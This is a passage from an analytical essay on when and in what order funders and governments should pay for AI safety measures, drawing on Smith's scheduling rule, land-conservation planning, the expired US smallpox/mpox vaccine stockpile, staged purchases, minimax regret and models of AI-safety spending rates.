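Factory managers face a similar problem when several jobs are waiting for one machine. The standard answer is Smith's rule. *Faster Minimization of Total Weighted Completion Time on Parallel Machines* (2025) states it as running the jobs on each machine in order of weight divided by processing time, highest first. A job's weight is the loss from each day it remains unfinished. For a buyer of safety measures, the weight corresponds to the value a measure loses per year of delay, and the processing time to the share of the yearly budget it uses. Smith's rule then ranks measures by how much value is lost by deferring them, per dollar spent.

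A small example shows why the division is necessary. A funder has 10 a year to spend. Measure A costs 20 and loses 6 each year until the funder has paid for it in full, while measure B costs 10 and loses 4 a year.

- If A comes first, the funder completes it after two years and B after three, for a total loss of 2 × 6 + 3 × 4 = 24.
- If B comes first, the funder completes it after one year and A after three, for a total loss of 1 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 22.

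A loses more per year, but B loses more per year for each dollar it costs, so B should come first.

Nobody will know these losses accurately for AI safety measures, but Smith's rule tolerates large errors. According to *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026), if jobs on a single machine can take up to α times as long as predicted, following the rule gives a weighted sum of completion times at most √α times the minimum. If a buyer underestimates some costs by a factor of four, its total loss from delay is therefore at most double the minimum. The same limit applies to underestimates of the yearly losses, because swapping weights and processing times and reversing the order of the jobs leaves the total unchanged.

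That guarantee holds only for losses that build up steadily. A window that closes on a set date causes no loss until then, and a large one afterward. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) describes a manager who always serves the job whose delay is currently causing the most loss relative to the work it needs. Jobs with deadlines cause no loss until they are late, so the manager gives them priority only then. In simulations, serving them sooner reduced the total loss substantially.

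Emergency medicine faces the same difficulty. A common triage method, START, sorts casualties by their current vital signs. In *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation*, Sigle, Berliner and colleagues (2023) instead ranked them by how long each would survive without treatment. In an invented crash with ten casualties, START put one patient in the least urgent group because the patient could still walk. The new model ranked that patient second, because the injuries were severe and the vital signs would soon collapse. All the patients were simulated, since doctors cannot ethically leave real ones untreated to see what happens, so the result supports looking ahead more than it supports this particular model.

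Loss from deferral covers only the coming year, which is sometimes too short a period. Suppose a buyer can afford one measure a year. Two of the measures are worth 50 each if bought this year or next, and nothing after that. A third is worth 40 now and loses 2 a year. Only the third loses value over the coming year, so ranking by loss from deferral puts it first. The buyer then has time to buy only one of the other two before they expire, for a total of 40 + 50 = 90. Buying the two expiring measures first and the third last would yield 50 + 50 + 36 = 136.

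To avoid this, the buyer can add up the cost of all the measures whose windows close by a given date and compare it with the money it is due to receive before then. Once the two are equal, the buyer has to start on those measures, even though none of them is losing value yet. This is likely to matter for AI, because one strong open-weight release could close several windows at once.

No simple score ranks every case correctly. *Deadline Scheduling as Restless Bandits* (2016) treats jobs that arrive at random with different deadlines, and notes that no known method can solve this general class of problem exactly at a realistic size. It gives examples in which the Whittle index, which scores each job separately, picks the wrong job when capacity is limited. But the index's shortfall from the optimum has an upper bound, and the index becomes close to optimal in some large systems.

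### What conservation planners found

The closest published idea to loss from deferral comes from land conservation, where buyers have a limited yearly budget and developers may take a site before the buyers can afford it. In *Spatial Targeting Strategies for Land Conservation*, Newburn, Berck and Merenlender (2004) studied this problem in Sonoma County, California, where owners were turning pasture and forest into houses and vineyards. The usual strategy was to buy the land with the most environmental benefit per dollar. This favoured cheap parcels, many of which were cheap because they were remote or had poor soil, which also made them unlikely to be developed. Newburn and colleagues proposed buying land to minimise the benefit lost to development, given each parcel's price and risk of being developed. A funder that ranks AI safety measures by benefit per dollar might likewise fill its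 list with cheap ones that would still be available in five years.

Machado, Stoms and colleagues (2006), in *Prioritizing Farmland Preservation Cost Effectively for Multiple Objectives*, made such a ranking for the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided the region into 5-by-5-kilometre squares and used a forecast of urban growth to estimate how much farming capacity each square would lose by 2050 without protection. The estimate included losses on farmland that stayed unpaved but had houses within 500 metres, since neighbours complain about farm practices. They did the same for scenery and for green belts around towns, combined the three losses into a social value, and divided it by the cost of protection. This method is flawed for a buyer with a yearly budget because it compares protecting a farm now with never protecting it. A farm that will certainly disappear by 2050, but not for twenty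 years, would rank high even though its protection can wait.

There is also evidence that estimating losses from delay matters less than it seems. *The power of information for targeting cost-effective conservation investments in multifunctional farmlands* reports that leaving out information about expected losses made farmland purchases only slightly less cost-effective, while leaving out costs was extremely inefficient. Loss estimates can change a ranking only if the losses differ a lot between candidates, and they probably differ more among AI safety measures than among farms in one region. In the earlier example, a year's delay removed 80% of the value of weight security and 5% of the value of a compensation scheme. Still, a buyer who has time to estimate only one thing well should probably choose costs.

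Exact methods can find the best sequence of purchases over several years, but Bonneau, Sabbadin and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic minimum set problem for reserve design*, note that these methods work only for small problems, such as ten conservation sites over six years with one purchase a year. Most planners use shortcuts instead. A "naive myopic" buyer ignores the risk of losing sites, while an "informed myopic" buyer considers that risk one year ahead, as in the loss-from-deferral calculation.

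Fixed plans also did badly when Meir, Andelman and Possingham (2004), in *Does conservation planning matter in a dynamic and uncertain world?*, simulated a buyer trying to protect 13 bird species on 12 sites over ten years. Sites came up for sale at random, and some lost their birds in the meantime. Two simple rules, which favoured sites that were hard to replace or that held many unprotected species, always achieved at least 80% of the best possible result. Buying only the sites in an ideal network drawn up at the start was the worst strategy in all but one case. With 1,000 sites, the fixed plan came out ahead only when the buyer had plenty of money and sites came up for sale often. Buying whatever became available was worse than either simple rule. An AI safety funder also can't predict when a law or a company will be open to change, so it would do better to redo its ranking every year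 than to commit to a five-year list.

### Measures that are already too late

The formula so far assumes that a measure works as soon as the buyer pays. If it has a lead time of ℓ years, and the chance that the window closes is q in every year, the chance that the window is still open when the measure takes effect is (1 − q)^ℓ. For a measure that is useless if it misses the window,

value of buying now = (1 − q)^ℓ × pB − c

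The synthesiser screening has a 50% yearly chance of closure. Its value depends heavily on how long the manufacturer needs to redesign the machine.

| Lead time | Chance that the window is still open when screening is ready | Value of buying now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| 6 months | 71% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 50% | −5 |
| 2 years | 25% | −12.5 |

If its lead time is more than about seven months, the screening is no longer worth buying at today's estimate of the danger, even though the manufacturer would still accept the money and might finish in time. The one-year version would be worth buying if bad news raised the chance of need to 50% while the window was still open, because its expected benefit would then be 0.5 × 50 = 25, which is more than the cost. The two-year version would be worth only 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 even then, so the government should drop it from the list.

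A longer lead time makes a measure more urgent, until the lead time exceeds the time left before the window closes and the measure becomes worthless. If the closing date is known, the loss from deferral is greatest just before the last useful day for ordering. It falls to zero the day after, because the measure can no longer be ready in time.

Buyers who rank by urgency alone will tend to spend on the cases where they can achieve least. Sigle and colleagues point out that when doctors and supplies are scarce, more people survive if less critical patients with better chances are treated before the worst injured. In Alberta, conservation efforts concentrated on the caribou herds at greatest risk of dying out, which lived on land rich in resources. *Selection of Reserves for Woodland Caribou Using an Optimization Approach* estimates that protecting the range of the fastest-declining herd would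 cost 8.2 times as much as an entire network of reserves chosen to meet a 60% protection target. It adds that protection is also least likely to succeed for the weakest herds.

A buyer can sometimes make a late measure worth buying by paying to speed it up. Cutting the redesign from one year to six months raises the expected benefit of the screening from 15 to 21.2. The government should pay at most 1.2 for this speed-up, rather than the full 6.2 increase, because it would not buy the slower version, and the faster version's benefit exceeds its cost by only 1.2. If the manufacturer wants more than that, the money should go to measures that still help after the machines are on sale, such as better surveillance for unusual outbreaks.

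### When measures affect one another

Scoring each measure separately doesn't work when one depends on another. Suppose a register of all DNA synthesisers costs 5 and does nothing by itself, but inspectors can't work without it. The inspections cost another 5 and would lose 4 from a year's delay. Delaying the register loses nothing by itself, so it ranks last, and the inspections can't start until it is bought. The buyer should rank the two as one measure that costs 10 and loses 4, or 0.4 per dollar. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues, 2020) extends Smith's rule to jobs that must follow one another in certain simple patterns. With further constraints, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A funder with a dozen measures can usually find the groups by hand.

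Measures can also duplicate each other. Suppose thefts would cause 50 units of expected harm, and each of two security systems independently stops 60% of them. Either system alone is worth 30 units. Together they stop 84% of thefts and are worth 42, so the second adds only 12. If each costs the equivalent of 20 units, the buyer should get only one, but a buyer who scored them separately would get both. Buyers therefore have to recalculate the value of the remaining measures after every purchase.

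The correct ranking divides the loss from waiting by whatever resource is scarce, which may not be money. Suppose a buyer has plenty of cash but only 12 months of a specialist engineer's time. One measure would lose 6 by waiting and needs all 12 months. Three others would lose 4 each and need 4 months each. If all four cost the same, loss per dollar favours the first measure, but the engineer could complete the other three in the same 12 months and avoid twice the loss. Large buyers can also create scarcity. Toth, Haight and Rogers (2011) found that conservation planners who ignore how their purchases affect land prices can protect significantly less than they could have. Similarly, if several AI safety funders all try to hire the same few security specialists this year, the main effect could be higher salaries.

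Windows can also depend on one another. Suppose a buyer defers two measures, each with an even chance of closure and each worth 15 next year if it is still open, and next year's budget will cover only one. If the windows close independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one will be open, so the pair has an expected value of 11.25. If a single event would close both, the chance is 50% and the expected value is 7.5. *A scenario optimization model for dynamic reserve site selection* (Snyder, Haight and ReVelle, 2004) handled such links between sites near Chicago by listing scenarios, each specifying which sites developers would have taken by the second period, and looking for the purchases that protected the most species on average across them. An AI funder could do this with a short list of scenarios, such as "a strong open model comes out in spring" or "Congress passes the chip bill".

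Finally, many measures keep some value after their windows close. A manufacturer that has already sold some unscreened machines can still add screening to the next batch. Suppose late screening is worth half as much as early screening. Buying it after bad news would still bring a net gain of 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5, so the threshold for buying now rises from one third to 40%. If late screening kept 80% of its value, waiting would be at least as good as buying now whatever the chance of closure. If it kept 40% or less, the threshold would stay at one third, because late screening would not be worth more than the 20 it costs.

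## How should wasted spending count if dangerous capabilities arrive late or never?

Anyone who buys protection against an uncertain danger will sometimes pay for something that never helps. The synthesiser screening is worth buying because its expected benefit of $30 million exceeds its $20 million cost, but there is a 70% chance that nobody will ever need it. If ten years passed without anyone needing it, critics could say the $20 million had achieved nothing.

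The break-even probability also determines how much waste a buyer should accept. It is c / B, where c is a measure's cost and B is its benefit if the danger arrives. For the screening, that is 20 / 100 = 20%. A buyer who made many purchases exactly at break-even would waste four out of five of them and lose nothing overall. If the screening cost $2 million instead of $20 million, the break-even probability would be 2%, and the buyer could accept waste 98% of the time. So an auditor who finds that most of a government's precautions went unused can't conclude that it overspent without also knowing how much harm the others prevented.

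### Never, late and too early

The simple formula assumes that the danger either arrives while the measure is working or never arrives. If it never arrives, the buyer loses the money spent on the measure. If it arrives late, the measure may still help, but it may be out of date, and the buyer will have paid to maintain it for years. If it arrives before the measure is ready, the buyer loses the money and suffers the harm.

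Let e be the chance that the danger, if it comes at all, comes before the measure is ready. Then

break-even probability = c / (B × (1 − e))

If e is one half, the break-even probability for the screening doubles to 40%, so a 30% chance that it will be needed no longer justifies buying it. For AI, e may be large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. It warns that if those leaders are right, many of the preparations it describes may not be ready in time.

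Buying a measure sooner makes it less likely to be ready too late, but adds years of maintenance if the danger is slow to come. Shortening the lead time helps with both problems, because the buyer can order later and still be ready.

### Upkeep and obsolescence

Suppose the screening costs $1 million a year to maintain, because someone has to keep its list of dangerous sequences current. Suppose also that a tenth of the remaining machines go out of use each year, so the benefit shrinks by 10% a year. If the danger arrives after T years or not at all, and the buyer pays for upkeep until then,

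break-even probability = (c + mT) / (B × (1 − d)^T)

where m is the yearly upkeep and d is the share of the benefit lost each year.

| Years until the danger would arrive | Total cost | Remaining benefit | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| 2 | $22 million | $81 million | 27% |
| 3 | $23 million | $73 million | 32% |
| 5 | $25 million | $59 million | 42% |
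| 10 | $30 million | $35 million | 86% |
| 12 | $32 million | $28 million | Over 100% |

With a 30% chance of need, the screening is worth buying if the danger would arrive in two years, but not if it would arrive in three. If the danger would take 12 years to arrive, the screening isn't worth buying today even if the danger is certain. Obsolescence matters more than upkeep. Over ten years, obsolescence alone would raise the break-even probability of need to 57%, compared with 30% for upkeep alone. Interest further weakens the case for buying early. At 5% a year, it raises the break-even probability for a five-year wait from 42% to 53%.

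These figures compare buying now with never buying. A buyer who expects a danger in ten years can wait eight years to order a durable measure and avoid most of the upkeep. Waiting may not be possible with an expiring measure, so a buyer who wants one must also pay for the upkeep.

Once the government has bought the screening, the $20 million is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what it does next. Suppose the 30% chance of an attempt was spread evenly over ten years, at 3% a year, and the first five years pass without one. That is some evidence that nobody is going to try, and the chance of an attempt in the remaining five years is now 15 / 85 = 18%, so the government would not buy the screening again at the original price. But it should still pay for upkeep, even if the first five years of spending look wasted. The chance of an attempt in the coming year is 3 / 85 = 3.5%, and the screening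 would still prevent $59 million of harm if one happened, so $1 million of upkeep has an expected benefit of $2.1 million.

### A vaccine stockpile that expired

The United States faced this kind of decision with Jynneos, a vaccine it bought in case of a smallpox attack. No attack came. Becker's Hospital Review's *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire* reports that 27,993,370 vials had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, and that officials repeatedly chose not to replace them. They paid instead to develop a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life, which then went years without approval.

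In May 2022 mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, began to spread in the United States. *How U.S. Let 20M Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine Expire* (Goldstein, 2022) reports that the stockpile had once held more than 20 million doses of vaccine but had only 2,400 left, enough for 1,200 people at two doses each. The country has since recorded more than 30,000 cases, which NEJM Journal Watch describes as a marked underestimate.

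The vaccine protects against both smallpox and mpox, but the expired doses were never needed for smallpox and were bought too early to be used against mpox. Officials who judged the vaccine only by the chance of a smallpox attack would have undervalued it. A buyer should count every danger that a measure would help with, including any that were not the reason for buying it.

The preference for a longer-lasting vaccine was reasonable in itself. Suppose a stock that lasts three years costs 20 and would prevent 100 of harm if the threat arrived. Covering ten years takes four purchases, for a total of 80, so the spending breaks even if the threat has an 80% chance of arriving in that time. A version that cost twice as much but lasted ten years would lower that to 40%. The plan's weakness was that it left the country with almost no usable doses between the old vaccine's expiry and the new one's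 approval. The health department was still buying other protection during those years. According to HSToday's *GAO*, it committed nearly $5 billion between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 money, to drugs and vaccines for emergencies, mostly against anthrax and smallpox.

### Paying in stages

Buyers can reduce waste through a staged purchase, in which a small payment now gives them the option to complete the measure later. In the synthesiser example, the government might pay the manufacturer $5 million to leave room for a screening module in the machine's design, and another $17 million next year if it decides to have the module fitted. Both stages together cost $22 million, which is $2 million more than buying the screening outright.

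Next year's research will put the chance of need at either 50% or 10%, with equal probability. If it is 50%, completing the measure brings an expected benefit of $50 million for $17 million, a gain of $33 million. If it is 10%, the expected benefit is only $10 million, so the government stops. In millions of dollars,

value of the staged purchase = 0.5 × 33 − 5 = 11.5

Buying outright is worth $10 million. The staged purchase costs slightly more if the signal is high, but if the signal is low, the government loses $5 million instead of $20 million. Staging remains the better choice as long as the first payment is below $6.5 million.

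The government could also pay nothing and wait a year. Waiting is worth 15 × (1 − q), where q is the chance that the window closes. It is better than paying the first instalment of the staged purchase only if q is below 23%.

The advantage of staging also depends on how much the research can change the estimated chance of need. If it could move that chance only to 40% or 20%, the government would complete the screening either way, because even a 20% chance gives an expected benefit of $20 million, and completing the screening would cost $17 million. The staged purchase would then be worth $8 million, and buying outright would be better because it avoids the extra $2 million cost of staging.

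The first payment also has to keep open the option of fitting the module next year. If there is more than a 9% chance that the manufacturer will be unable or unwilling to fit it then, the government should buy outright. The threshold falls to 6% if the government would not discover that the module was going to be too late until after it had paid the second instalment.

Delay in the second stage was one of the problems with mpox. The US health department owned more vaccine in bulk, but the vaccine had to be bottled before anyone could use it. Political Wire's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine* (2022) quotes a New York Times report that the shortage arose partly because the department failed to ask for bottling early in the outbreak. According to CIDRAP's *GAO report*, three months of confusion passed before the department ordered the right number of doses. The Government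 Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that state and local officials had difficulty getting and using vaccines and tests. GAO (2024) concluded that this may have led to unnecessary suffering. In August 2022, regulators authorised injections into the skin that used a fifth of the normal dose.

The department had paid for the expensive part and was slow to take the cheap final step. Someone who buys an AI safety measure in stages should therefore decide in advance what signal will trigger the second payment and who has the authority to make it. How long the second stage takes also matters, because a signal that arrives six months before the danger is of little use if finishing it takes a year.

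### Can a 95% chance of waste be acceptable?

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) defend much more waste than any of these examples involve. They want governments to build up their capacity to regulate AI before deciding what rules to impose, and to spend "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if the money for a given policy has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some good effect would make it "justified a thousand times over in expectation".

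They argue that there is a real possibility that AI will transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Nobody knows what such AI will be like, so governments need the means to respond to many outcomes. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will probably be too late. The measures they favour would cost AI companies very little, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost, which is small compared with the stakes. Bullock (2026) later restated the argument without the 95% figure, saying that even a small chance of such AI makes the case overwhelmingly strong.

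A 95% chance of waste doesn't rule a measure out. With a 5% chance of success, a measure breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost, which is plausible for a good precaution. For the expected benefit to repay the cost "a thousand times over", success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. The total stakes may well be that large, but the relevant benefit is the difference this one programme would make to them. Winter and Bullock don't estimate that difference, and "some positive impact" could be very small.

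A more serious problem is that if the stakes are large enough, every measure passes the test, so a buyer can't use it to decide which to buy first. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, and three measures each cost $100 million and have a 5% chance of having any effect.

| Fall in the chance of catastrophe if the measure works | Expected benefit | Expected benefit if the stakes are 100 times larger |
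|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 million | $500 million |

All three measures are worth their price at the higher stakes, but the weakest isn't at the lower stakes. Even at the higher stakes, one measure is still a thousand times better than another. Raising the stakes is a reason to spend more in total, but it doesn't change their ranking because it multiplies every benefit by the same number. To decide what to buy this year, the government still has to estimate how much each measure would achieve and how much of that it would lose by waiting.

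The argument would also apply to pandemics, nuclear war and other possible disasters. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Suppose each of three disasters would destroy half of a country's income, and preventing each costs 40% of it. Each prevention is worthwhile on its own, but all three would cost 120% of the country's income. Martin and Pindyck found that judging such projects separately can lead to policies far from the best.

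That problem is slight for a testing institute that costs a tiny fraction of national income, and it becomes serious only as spending approaches "almost unlimited". Governments may run out of people to hire before they run out of money. Winter and Bullock themselves say that governments struggle to recruit AI experts because private companies can pay orders of magnitude more. The title of Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, suggests that the economist Charles Jones treats the right amount as something to calculate.

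Winter and Bullock would reject measures likely to do more harm than good, and they worry about hindering innovation. They accept that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled, and that preparation might not be enough if transformative AI were imminent. Their 95% argument is convincing for inexpensive measures that could plausibly make a large difference, but it is much less useful to an official who has to choose among forty proposals on a fixed budget.

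### How fast should a funder spend?

A foundation with money invested has to decide how much to spend each year, since money spent on a false alarm won't be there for a real one. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice in detail for funders concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. The model's inputs are now badly out of date, but its structure is still useful.

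Cook and Corlouer model a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder divides its spending between research on making AI safe and influence over the people who develop AI, and invests the rest. Spending has diminishing returns, and they estimate that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness on the day it arrives. The first increases in preparedness raise that chance only slightly, further increases raise it a lot, and beyond a certain point more preparedness makes little difference. Cook and Corlouer searched numerically for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates.

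The best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year, were roughly these:

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend faster. A harder problem called for faster spending if AGI was likely to come soon, but for more saving if it was likely to come late, because the funder would have time to build up enough capital to reach the steep part of the curve. The gain from spending at the best rate, rather than a steady 4% a year, ranged from about 39% in the medium-difficulty case with a median AGI date of 2030 to less than 2% in the hard case with a median of 2050.

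The model also includes obsolescence. Cook guessed that the stock of research loses about 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in 2.8 years because the companies a funder influences may fall behind others. For a measure that costs 20 and initially has a benefit of 100, five years of decay would raise the break-even probability from 20% to 23% at the research rate, or to 70% at the influence rate. If these guesses are about right, a funder who expects dangerous capabilities to arrive late should be much more willing to buy research early than influence.

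Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm" to the model, a clear signal that AGI is a known time away. If funders could spend 10% of their money in the six months after it, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. If they could spend 20% over a year, it rose by 56%. Spending after the alarm is similar to the second payment in a staged purchase, but the prospect of an alarm made it best to spend faster beforehand rather than save up for it. The result assumes that the alarm gives the exact date, which real warnings are unlikely to do.

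The inputs date from October 2022, when forecasters on the website Metaculus put the median arrival of AGI at 2040. Cook based the estimate of $4 billion for AI safety on fortunes that included $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency company collapsed the following month. Cook also assumed that the money was growing by 20% a year. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about some of them for only five minutes. Forecasts have since moved earlier, so the 2030 column is probably the most relevant now. But 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is about four years away now, so a funder would need to rerun the model before using its percentages.

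The value a model gives to leftover money can greatly change its results. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder gets nothing from money it still has when AGI arrives, so by spending on a measure that proves unnecessary, it loses only the chance to buy a better one later. An earlier, simpler model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives leftover money some value after a good outcome. Its best spending rate is also higher when AGI is near, but never exceeds 5% a year, even when the median arrival is only ten years away. In a draft of that model, leftover money had no value, and the best spending rates were much higher, reaching 100% under some conditions. A foundation that would otherwise spend its money on malaria should count what it gives up there, and should expect a lower rate than Cook and Corlouer's.

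Cook later extended the model to estimate the value of better AGI forecasts. He used two forecasts, a "short" one with a median arrival of 2027 and a "medium" one with a median of 2039. A funder that was nearly certain of the medium forecast improved its modelled success by about 40% if it became convinced of the short one and changed its spending to match. The reverse change improved it by about 20%. Changes of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence had almost no value. So a forecast is worth paying for if it might overturn a confident view, but refining an already uncertain view does little to improve the choice of spending rate.

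Funders also have to consider how much their money could achieve under each timeline. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that they have longer to build up resources and improve their strategy if dangerous capabilities arrive later. This is a reason not to plan only for the earliest dates, even if those are the most alarming.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

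If a buyer can't reliably estimate the chance that screening will be needed, they have at least three ways to decide whether to spend $20 million on it, and these can lead to different decisions.

Expected value requires a single best guess of the probability. If that guess is 30%, buying is worth 10 and the government buys, but at 10% buying is worth −10 and it doesn't. The method gives a clear answer, but a small change in a poorly supported guess can reverse it.

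For a break-even analysis, the government needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 20%. If experts' estimates run from 25% to 60%, it can buy without settling their dispute, and if they run from 1% to 10%, it can decline. If they run from 10% to 40%, the government can't decide from the analysis alone, but it can see which disagreement is worth spending money to resolve.

The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, and it requires no probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. If the government buys the screening and nobody needs it, its regret is the 20 it spent. If it doesn't buy and the danger arrives, its regret is the net benefit it missed, 100 − 20 = 80. Under this rule, the government should therefore buy the screening.

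For a simple choice like this one, a measure is worth buying under minimax regret if it costs less than half of the harm it would prevent. This is the same threshold as expected value with a 50% chance that the measure is needed, and it doesn't change even if the true chance is one in a million. The rule can therefore justify almost any measure, as can the argument from very large stakes. It is safer to use the rule only for dangers that have already passed some test of plausibility.

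The rule also counts heavily against the staged purchase. If the signal is low but the danger arrives anyway, the government has spent 5 and missed a net benefit of 80.

| Choice | Regret if the danger arrives | Regret if it doesn't | Worst regret | Expected value at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy outright | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Buy in stages | 2 after a high signal, 85 after a low one | 22 after a high signal, 5 after a low one | 85 | 11.5 |
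| Don't buy | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The staged purchase has the highest expected value but also the largest possible regret, which comes from an outcome with only a 5% chance. A government that trusts the research should buy in stages, while one that suspects the research could be badly wrong has a good reason to buy outright. If it can buy part of the screening at a proportional price, the minimax-regret choice is to cover 80% of the machines, which limits its regret to 16 whether or not the danger arrives.

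In a larger application, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. Without intervention, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. In the main scenario, the laboratory's AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is an assumption taken from another group's scenario and not an estimate of the real risk.

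A regulator can change the split, but it has to fix the new one before it knows how safety research works. The split must not deprive customers of more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or delay any advance in capability by more than a year. Gan considers 13 possibilities, such as safety research being less productive than expected or its results not carrying over to stronger models. He then finds the split with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the split a regulator would choose if it knew which possibility was true.

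If customers can use all the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends, the best fixed split leaves capability research at 50% and raises safety to 14.5%, at customers' expense. Its results include these:

| What turns out to be true | Chance of catastrophe | Regret, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 96.75% | 0.00 |
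| Safety research also makes AI more capable | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Safety research gains from growing computing power, and also makes AI more capable | 36.18% | 5.90 |
| Danger continues at full strength after the 18 months | 99.25% | 0.00 |

Regret is highest, at 5.90 points, in the case with the lowest chance of catastrophe in the table. It is zero in some of the most dangerous cases because a better-informed regulator could not have found a better split among those Gan tested. A low-regret policy may therefore be the best of several bad ones. Gan also notes that regret measured this way shrinks when catastrophe is nearly certain, because the probabilities can then differ only slightly.

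In the ten possibilities where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, regret never exceeds 0.28 points at any of the three budgets Gan tried, so the regulator loses very little by not knowing how productive safety research is. But if safety research also speeds up capability, moving computing power into it causes less delay and takes less from customers, so a regulator who knew this could move more. Finding out whether safety research speeds up capability would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while finding out whether it is unproductive would leave the worst regret at 5.90.

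These results cover only fixed splits in one scenario, and Gan doesn't include the cost of finding out. But they agree with the farmland research, in which information about costs improved purchases far more than information about expected losses.

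## Do we learn about AI's dangers by waiting or by using it?

Learning is the main reason to delay an irreversible step. In the valley example, developing at once was worth 20, while waiting was worth 30 if we learned something in the meantime and only 10 if we didn't.

Most of the calculations so far have assumed *learning by waiting*, in which information comes with time alone. But people may discover some facts about AI only by building or using it, which is *learning by doing*. A company that holds back a tutoring model to find out how it affects pupils may know little more a year later.

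### Freeman's objection

A. Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting depends on how the planner learns. Suppose the planner can learn the valley's value only by developing some of it, and that developing any amount, however small, is enough. Developing 1% now gains 0.1. After good news the planner develops the rest and gains 60, and after bad news the planner loses 0.4. This plan is worth 0.1 + ½ × 60 − ½ × 0.4 = 29.9, compared with 10 for leaving the whole valley alone.

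Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but doubted that it applied very often. They thought this depended on whether development is the only source of the information and how much development is needed to get it. To find out whether there is oil off the California coast, somebody has to drill exploratory wells. But the uncertainty is more often about what development would destroy, and a separate research programme can usually investigate that. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a valley's plants without clearing the valley.

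AI raises both kinds of question. The AI Security Institute used simulated networks to learn how well models could hack, without anyone attacking a real company. It would be much harder to simulate what happens to a school system when every pupil has an AI tutor that will also do their homework.

The value of a small trial depends heavily on how much development it takes to learn the truth. Suppose the chance of learning it equals the share of the valley developed, so that a 1% trial has a 1% chance of revealing it. The trial is then worth only 10.3. The best plan is to develop three quarters of the valley, which is worth 21.25.

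### When testing saves more of the valley

Learning by doing can lead to less development. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a planner who might learn either by waiting or by developing land as a test. Testing can lead a planner who would otherwise have developed all the land to keep part of it undeveloped.

Suppose waiting has only a 40% chance of revealing the valley's value. Preserving the valley is then worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18, which is less than the 20 from developing it all now, so a planner who can learn only by waiting develops everything. Now let development add to the chance of learning, by 0.4 percentage points for each 1% of the valley developed. If x is the share developed now,

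value = 10 + 10x + 20 × (0.4 + 0.4x) × (1 − x) = 18 + 10x − 8x²

This peaks at about 21.1, when x is 62.5%. The planner leaves more than a third of the valley undeveloped for now, because the information is useful only if some land is still undeveloped.

When little is lost by waiting, the chance to test may instead lead to some development, whereas a planner who could learn only by waiting would have developed nothing. Attanasi and Montesano also found that tests are worth more when information is likely to arrive by itself, so paying for outside research doesn't make a trial release pointless.

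### Two models of AI with opposite advice

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that we learn about a technology's dangers by waiting. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop pupils using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

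Society learns from the absence of disaster, and it learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors have switched to the technology. If μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause its disaster at a yearly rate λ, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as no disaster occurs. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so μ is still about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

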